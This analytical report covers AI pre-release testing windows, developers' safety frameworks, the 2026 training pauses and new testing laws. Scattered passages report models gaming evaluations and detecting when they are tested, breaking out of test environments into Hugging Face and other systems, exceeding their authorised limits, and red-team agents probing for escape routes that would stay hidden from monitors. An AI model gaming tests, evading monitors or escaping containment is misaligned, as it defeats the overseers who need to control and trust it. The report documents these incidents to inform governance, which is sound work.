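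OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and published statements about the model describe longer safeguard work by the company and fuller access for one evaluator. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards. METR (2026) reported receiving the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. These statements don't settle whether outside testers had more time, because the "multiple weeks" refers to OpenAI's own work.

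The following month, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". The article did not name the testers or identify which models they had less time to test. It is evidence that the complaint extended beyond the disputes of 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show how many evaluators had the same experience.

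Some testers have probably had less time to test models since 2022, but it is harder to establish how much of the reduction competition caused. The direct evidence that competition was the motive comes from anonymous sources, and a company might also shorten its tests because it has better tools or because a new model differs little from the last one. Most of the evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI, so it can't show whether other developers allow more.

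### Why the windows don't form a series

An analyst could report GPT-4o's testing period as one week or nearly four months, depending on which tests they count. The tests under OpenAI's safety framework took a week. External red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, but part of that period came after the launch in May.

The end of a testing window is also becoming harder to define. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company started with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, before a wider release. Someone counting days of testing could reasonably stop at either the limited release or the wider one.

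Developers could fix much of this by publishing when each evaluator first received a checkpoint, when it received the final version, when its results were due, and when the public got access. They should also state how many queries each evaluator could run, because a month with a slow connection may allow less testing than a weekend with a fast one.

### What automation can speed up

OpenAI's argument about automation has some merit. A company that once paid experts to read thousands of answers may now use software to mark them overnight. If automation let testers find defects ten times as fast, a 5-day test would find about 57% of them, close to the 63% found by a 60-day test at the old speed.

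The gain applies to tests that someone has already designed, and is much smaller when testers don't yet know what to look for. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, the Financial Times was told that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Software that repeats a fixed list of questions could finish in an hour without ever finding them.

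Automatic scores are also becoming harder to interpret, and faster marking does not help with that. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and recognise when they are being evaluated. People then have to read the test records to work out whether a model scored well because it behaves safely or because it detected the test. Amin Karbasi, an AI scientist at Cisco, said that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training their models on it.

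### The position of outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators may not benefit from automation even when they have the software. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model with other testers, and that the developer limits the number of requests. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 requests an hour and an evaluator needs 100,000. One evaluator would finish in just over four days, but if four evaluators with the same needs shared the connection equally, each would take almost 17 days.

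Good tests also cost more as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious unpublished software flaws. The flaws have to be unpublished because a model could look up the answer to a known one. Canal said he would need to buy information about them on a market where one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. Larger tests also use more computing power.

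Evaluators have little leverage to get better conditions, because developers usually give them access voluntarily. Chan said that evaluators have to stay on a developer's "good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to this dependence. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report or refuses to finish its tests in three days risks losing access to the next model. The factories in the Gujarat experiment had similar power over auditors they could choose and pay.

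In return for better access, an evaluator may have to let a company approve what it publishes. For its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post before publication. A company has a fair reason to check that an evaluator won't reveal trade secrets or a way around its safeguards. But a right to approve the whole post goes further, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed the conclusions. METR did disclose the condition at the top of its post. A narrower agreement could let the company remove listed kinds of secret information while leaving the findings and their wording to the evaluator.

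Government testers have had a similar problem. The Decoder reported that, as of April 2025, OpenAI and similar companies had made only voluntary commitments to the US and UK authorities. But a government can put more pressure on a company than a private evaluator can, because it can propose a law or stop buying the company's products. This may be why OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. When the Washington Post reported on GPT-4o, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies followed their own safety policies or used credible methods.

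### Testing before the model is finished

A test just before release may come too late for an AI model that can use computers. The developer gives the model tools and tasks long before the public can use it, so it could do harm during that time. The timing is more reasonable for a product like a smoke alarm, which does no harm before customers get it.

In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A check at the point of release could not have prevented this, because nobody had yet decided to release anything. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier. He thinks a capable model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal tests, so outside evaluators should start work during training.

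Earlier testing could also weaken the effect of competition. If evaluators test checkpoints during training, they do much of their work before the model is ready to sell, after which each day of delay costs the developer most. Developers would also learn about a dangerous capability while they could still change the training.

A checkpoint test can't fully replace a test of the final version, because later training may change how the model behaves. Developers would need to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version and report what had changed since the last full round. Early testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Chan supports earlier tests, tighter isolation and closer monitoring, but he doubts these measures can reliably contain a system much more intelligent than the people who built the container. A developer should therefore check its containment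 before evaluators or its own staff test a model's ability to break into computers.

To do this work, an outside evaluator needs regular access to unfinished models and to information about how the developer plans to use them. Access that starts a week before release is not enough. One way to provide regular access is to embed evaluators in the company for months at a time. They could then see results that the developer might not think to send, and wouldn't need a new invitation for each model.

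Embedded evaluators could face the same pressures as the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. To reduce that risk, someone other than the developer should pay the evaluators and decide whether they stay. Their contract should let them publish their findings, except for specified secrets, without the developer's approval. It should also name someone outside the company whom they can tell immediately if they find a serious danger during a training run.

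## Release gates that AI developers set for themselves

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides whether to release it anyway. The developer's promises about how it will respond to a bad result are in its safety framework, which it writes and can change.

The first safety framework dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more later made the same commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

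### From a threshold to a decision

A framework that works as a release gate has five parts. OpenAI's rules on computer hacking have all of them:

- The capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for extra protection. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical, covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
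- The evaluation is the required test, which estimates whether the model has reached that level.
- The required safeguard is what the developer must add if it has. This might be closer monitoring, filters that block dangerous requests, or a limit on who can use the model.
- The decision-maker judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
- The power to amend lets someone change any of the other four.

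A smoke alarm that fails its smoke test can't be sold, but an AI model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if the developer is satisfied with its safeguards. The developer therefore judges both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and the second judgement is often vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High level, one below Critical, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

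The first judgement can also be wrong if the evaluation misses what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Business Standard described a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that tests using single questions may also miss how a model behaves in a long conversation. In one of its examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the scam is apparent only from the whole conversation. Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in such a simulated conversation.

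METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting release and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve included provisions for revising the framework itself.

### Three frameworks compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, February 2026 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| What crossing a threshold triggers | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well | Before 2026, required safeguards or a pause. Now mainly published safety goals and risk reports | A review of whether the company has reduced the risk enough |
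| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can amend it | The company | The board, after consulting a trust that helps choose directors | The company |

These companies can change their rules without outside approval. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an outside check, because its members have no financial stake in the company, but the policy only requires the board to consult the trust.

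The three companies also word their thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.2, applied its threshold to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and its definition named no baseline.

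A fixed baseline helps prevent competitors' releases from weakening the gate. If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was available on release day, a rival's dangerous model would make OpenAI's next one look safer without making it any less useful to a criminal.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed more general thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They called perplexity the closest thing to a model's IQ and said OpenAI would publish its own figures. A single number would be easier to check than a judgement about novices and weapons, but it can't show which dangerous tasks a model has learned. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

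### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

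OpenAI's reason was that holding back prevents less harm once a rival offers the same dangerous help. The conditions vary widely in strength. Suppose the smoke-alarm company has a 60-second limit and a rival starts selling an alarm that takes 120 seconds. If the company had promised only to stay more protective than the rival, it could sell an alarm that takes 119 seconds. A family that would otherwise have bought the rival's alarm would be warned one second sooner, but a family that would have had the 60-second alarm would be warned 59 seconds later. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of what everyone else would do.

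Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But if a third company had weak safeguards and had made no such promise, both could lower theirs almost to its level.

OpenAI's rivals had made similar allowances. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

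### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

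Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This resembles the result in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. It also means Anthropic withdrew the pledge for cases where a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

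The change is defensible if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, because the pledge then gave the public false assurance, and a weaker promise that the company means to keep is more honest. But a firm rule gives staff something to cite in an argument with their managers and makes any departure visible. Continuing to train without the required safeguards would have breached the old policy, whereas the new one may require only an explanation in a risk report, and outsiders can't easily check whether a lead is "significant".

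According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, Anthropic made another pledge in June 2026, to slow down if every rival did the same. The writer called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a less visible way that oversight can weaken. A company keeps its review bodies and published principles, but the reviewers get less time, can only advise, or can't take an objection to someone with authority. These are signs to look for when a framework's text stays the same. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents and reports. All four faced intense competition. With no company under less pressure for comparison, the study can't show that competition caused the problems.

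### Safety reports that came late

The safety report published with a model is usually how outsiders learn whether the developer followed its framework. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one and published a short report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model.

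Either explanation could be fair for a minor or limited release, but the company decides which releases get that label. The developer may have run every required test, but when the report is late, outsiders can't check until customers are already using the model.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got past limits on their tests or training and reached other organisations' systems. Both companies then stopped or postponed some of their work. OpenAI has since resumed most of what it stopped.

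| What the company held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed 1 October |
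| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

### What OpenAI stopped in August

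On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence at that point and did not designate the model Critical until 1 September. A gate should apply before the answer is certain, as this one did, because waiting for proof lets risky work continue.

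The framework could lead to this pause because its Critical level covers development as well as release. The company had also applied the framework in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology but had not reached it. OpenAI said in its August statement on Astra that it had set out stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security at that time.

The training pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that some Astra work already met the new standard, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first. (Alignment is the effort to make a model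 behave as its developers intend.)

OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, and not simply a reaction to the July breach of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI says it paused some uses of its frontier models immediately after the breach, before it had announced anything about Astra's level.

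OpenAI also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It monitors the model's activity with software meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

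OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The rules require training to run offline and work to stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

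### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after another incident, and covered training and internal use of its most capable models. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and engineers fixed the weaknesses the agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

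That is useful evidence, but OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided to restart. It announced the restart about three weeks afterwards, on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

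According to Infobae, Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company had decided on it without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They had a reason to stress the disadvantage because they were arguing for shared rules. Still, going 11 days without training its best models probably does set a company back when rivals are close.

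### Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and says that the company had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

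Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Most customers could still use Astra for other work, but not its most dangerous ability. The restriction works only if the filters are hard to bypass, because the public and the testers use versions of the same underlying model.

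Astra's release shows that a threshold's name is a poor guide to what the company will do. The framework let OpenAI sell the model even though it was at the Critical level, which a reader might take to mean that it would stay in the laboratory.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the clearest public example of a developer's own evaluation stopping a planned launch.

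In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

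A short gap can mean that the gate worked, if OpenAI corrected the behaviour that had stopped GPT-6.1. It can also mean that managers accepted the new result because they had already missed one launch. Comparing both models' results on the same test with the pass mark OpenAI had set before the first result would show which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

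On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for the company's next model from November to January, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Asianet Newsable reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

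Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. They never saw the original November date, they won't see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The same commentary cites the best evidence that the delay was real, Anthropic's share prospectus. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the writer accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before most newspapers reported it.

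Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning the news spread. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay was costly.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced a new internal gate. Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

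The 14-day wait slows Anthropic's research only slightly today, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, they do in 14 days with the old model what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore becomes harder to keep as models get better at AI research, which is also when it matters most.

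Two weeks is a short time for finding hidden defects. If testers need 60 days on average to find a given defect, as in the earlier example, a 14-day wait gives them a 21% chance of finding it. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would raise that chance to between 63% and 78%.

The exemption may be harder to enforce than the length of the wait. Research that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably could count as alignment but also produce a better research assistant. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as alignment. A stricter version would have someone outside the research team classify each project before the wait begins and keep a list of the exemptions, as with any other waiver.

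### Why some gates held and others weakened

Recent breaches are the most obvious explanation for the pauses, but that explanation fits an earlier delay at Anthropic less well. OpenAI stopped work soon after breaches in July and September, whereas neither company was responding to such a breach when it loosened its rules. Tech Trenches reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That delay began before the summer's breaches became public. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic began holding back the model in the same month that it removed a promise to pause.

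OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in August, and each may have found it easier to slow down because the other was doing so. But both had also just had incidents, so they might have paused in the same month without influencing each other. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Altman and Brockman said they didn't know their rivals' standards, which is evidence against a coordinated pause in September, although they could still have known that Anthropic had slowed down.

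Public attention is even harder to separate from the incidents that caused it. Siddiqui describes resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers in the weeks before OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February despite press coverage, but public attention was much lower then. By the time Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, it had recently gone public and its statements moved its share price.

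OpenAI's pause of some Astra work is the one good example in favour of the framework's text. The rules required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI paused the work that lacked them. But Hugging Face had been breached only weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have paused the work without the rule. The September pause followed an incident and did not depend on a model crossing a new threshold. Anthropic's delays came after it had removed its pledge to pause. A company can evidently stop without a rule requiring it to, but these cases can't show whether a rule alone would be enough.

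How little the companies stood to lose by pausing may explain more than any of these. In every case the company kept selling its existing products while it postponed something unfinished, and none of the pauses whose length OpenAI published lasted more than a few weeks. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, so it may have had less to lose from a pause than a company with spare computing power. The safety reasons may still be sincere, but a company that has kept to its release gates when delays did little harm to its business may not do so when the harm would be greater.

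Removing a pledge gives managers more freedom, and a voluntary pause is one way to use it. A company that wants to decide each case for itself could weaken its rules and still pause, without changing its mind about safety. The record also overstates how often companies show restraint, because a company has reason to announce a pause and much less reason to announce that it considered one and carried on.

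A more informative case would be a finished, profitable model that failed an internal test when there had been no recent incident and a rival was about to release its own model. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved it only eight days after the September incident.

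## Making AI testing a legal duty

A safety framework is a weak check on model releases if the company that wrote it can also change it. Since 2025, governments have begun to back testing with laws. The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Under the EU, California and New York laws, developers can still release a model without official approval.

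### A duty to test and a duty to keep a promise

Suppose one country requires every maker of smoke alarms to run a smoke test by the best available method, while its neighbour requires each maker to publish a testing policy and follow it. A maker that runs no smoke test breaks the law in the first country, but in the second it does so only if its policy promised one. In the second country, a careful maker that promised a 90-day trial and stopped after 60 days could be fined, while a rival that promised 30 days and completed them would face no penalty.

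Companies under the second kind of law therefore have a reason to promise less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's law alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. The reason may be innocent, since a legal filing has to cover the topics the statute lists. But if the two documents differ, Anthropic could depart from its main policy without breaking the law.

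A duty to follow a published policy is still better than a voluntary promise, because ignoring the policy becomes an offence. It also suits legislators who don't yet know which tests to prescribe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes this as an evidence dilemma, since acting early may lock in bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In response, California lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it.

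### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires testing by developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model using standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It must also carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In addition, the developer must assess and reduce risks from developing, selling or using the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay (activemind.legal, *Article 55*).

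These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, regardless of what the company has promised. But Article 55 sets no minimum testing time and no pass mark, and the phrase "state of the art" leaves a lot of room for argument.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills some of the gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluation as work that continues throughout a model's life. Companies that sign the code promise to proceed with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable, and to report their assessment to the EU's AI Office.

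Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to a summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption is a form of substitution, and it can go wrong as the Genesis project's comparison with Stardust did, if the two models differ in the respect that matters. The second could become routine if few evaluators are qualified.

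Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it meets the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

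The Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market and excludes research and development before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A company that used a powerful model internally for a year and never sold it in Europe could fall outside the testing duty altogether. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which happened during one of OpenAI's tests, considerably strengthened METR's argument.

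Regulators are supposed to learn from incident reports when earlier tests have missed something, but companies may disagree about what they have to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason, so OpenAI's silence doesn't establish that it broke the law.

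### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a requirement that goes further than the EU Act.

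SB 53 does not require a model to pass any specific test. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would expose a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause training, but it would not prevent one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act is in force from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach but adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor could make a developer's account of its own testing more believable, especially if the developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

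The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that in July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, but that it was unclear how voluntary the scheme would be. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no legal force either.

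| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer test? | Its most capable general-purpose models, for systemic risks | Whatever its own framework promises, which must address catastrophic risks | Much the same as in California | Nothing specific |
| When? | The Act sets no date. The code expects a report around release | Before it publishes its summary, due by release | Much the same, from January 2027 | No set time |
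| Who tests? | The developer, plus outsiders under the code, with two exemptions | The developer, which must disclose any outside role | The developer | The company, with an outside auditor for its controls |
| Does release wait for official approval? | No, but the Commission can later restrict or recall a model | No | No | No |
| Who can waive or change the requirement? | Nobody can waive the Act's duty, but a developer can choose not to sign the code | The developer can amend its framework | The developer can amend its framework | Any company can stop complying |
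| What is the largest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days' sales. California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes' sales. If skipping a test would bring in an extra $100 million and the chance of a penalty is one in four, skipping loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds $400 million. The EU's maximum fine would be enough, but California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach that amount. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter a company more than California's fine does.

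### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, but released it without safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' wishes. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model treated as High, in addition to safeguards against criminals who might use it.

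OpenAI denied any violation. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and was meant to require those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that independence.

Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Unless the attorney general or a court decides which reading is right, the alleged breach will remain disputed and unproven.

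The two sides argued about what OpenAI had meant by a passage in its own document, which OpenAI was best placed to explain. Neither had to show whether the model was safe. Under a direct duty to test, they would have argued about whether OpenAI's evaluations were good enough. California could reduce the problem by requiring regulators to interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. A company that wanted the narrower meaning would then have to write it down before release.

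### Proposals for a power to block

By June 2026 Anthropic, which had supported several state disclosure laws, was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. It proposed mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The Decoder reported that the proposal, which was based on aircraft inspections, would let a government agency block a model or pull it from use.

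Its chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summary of the essay, lists them as follows, and notes that they would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
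- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's, in the way that bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go into further training or use unless its safety and security had improved to match.

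The power to block is the largest change from existing US law. It would resemble the rule that full production of a new weapon must wait for a report, except that the tester could also block deployment. Amodei has outlined the proposal but left the hard drafting for later. Mowshowitz supports compulsory tests but points out that the main laboratories already test their models, and that neither the tests nor the audits are sure to have "teeth". He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough, because a company that wanted to game its report probably could.

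Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has called for an international authority modelled on drug control. Before selling a model, companies would have to supply evidence comparing its expected benefits with its possible harms, according to Libnanews, which reported his interview with the British press.

The difference between the two proposals is clearest when a regulator runs out of time. If an agency must find a reason to block a model, the model goes ahead when the agency finds none. Patent examiners work under a similar rule, and they grant more patents when they have fewer hours. Under a drug-style rule, the model stays off the market until the company has made its case, so a staff shortage causes delay instead of lenient approval. Amodei's law could work either way, depending on how Congress wrote it.

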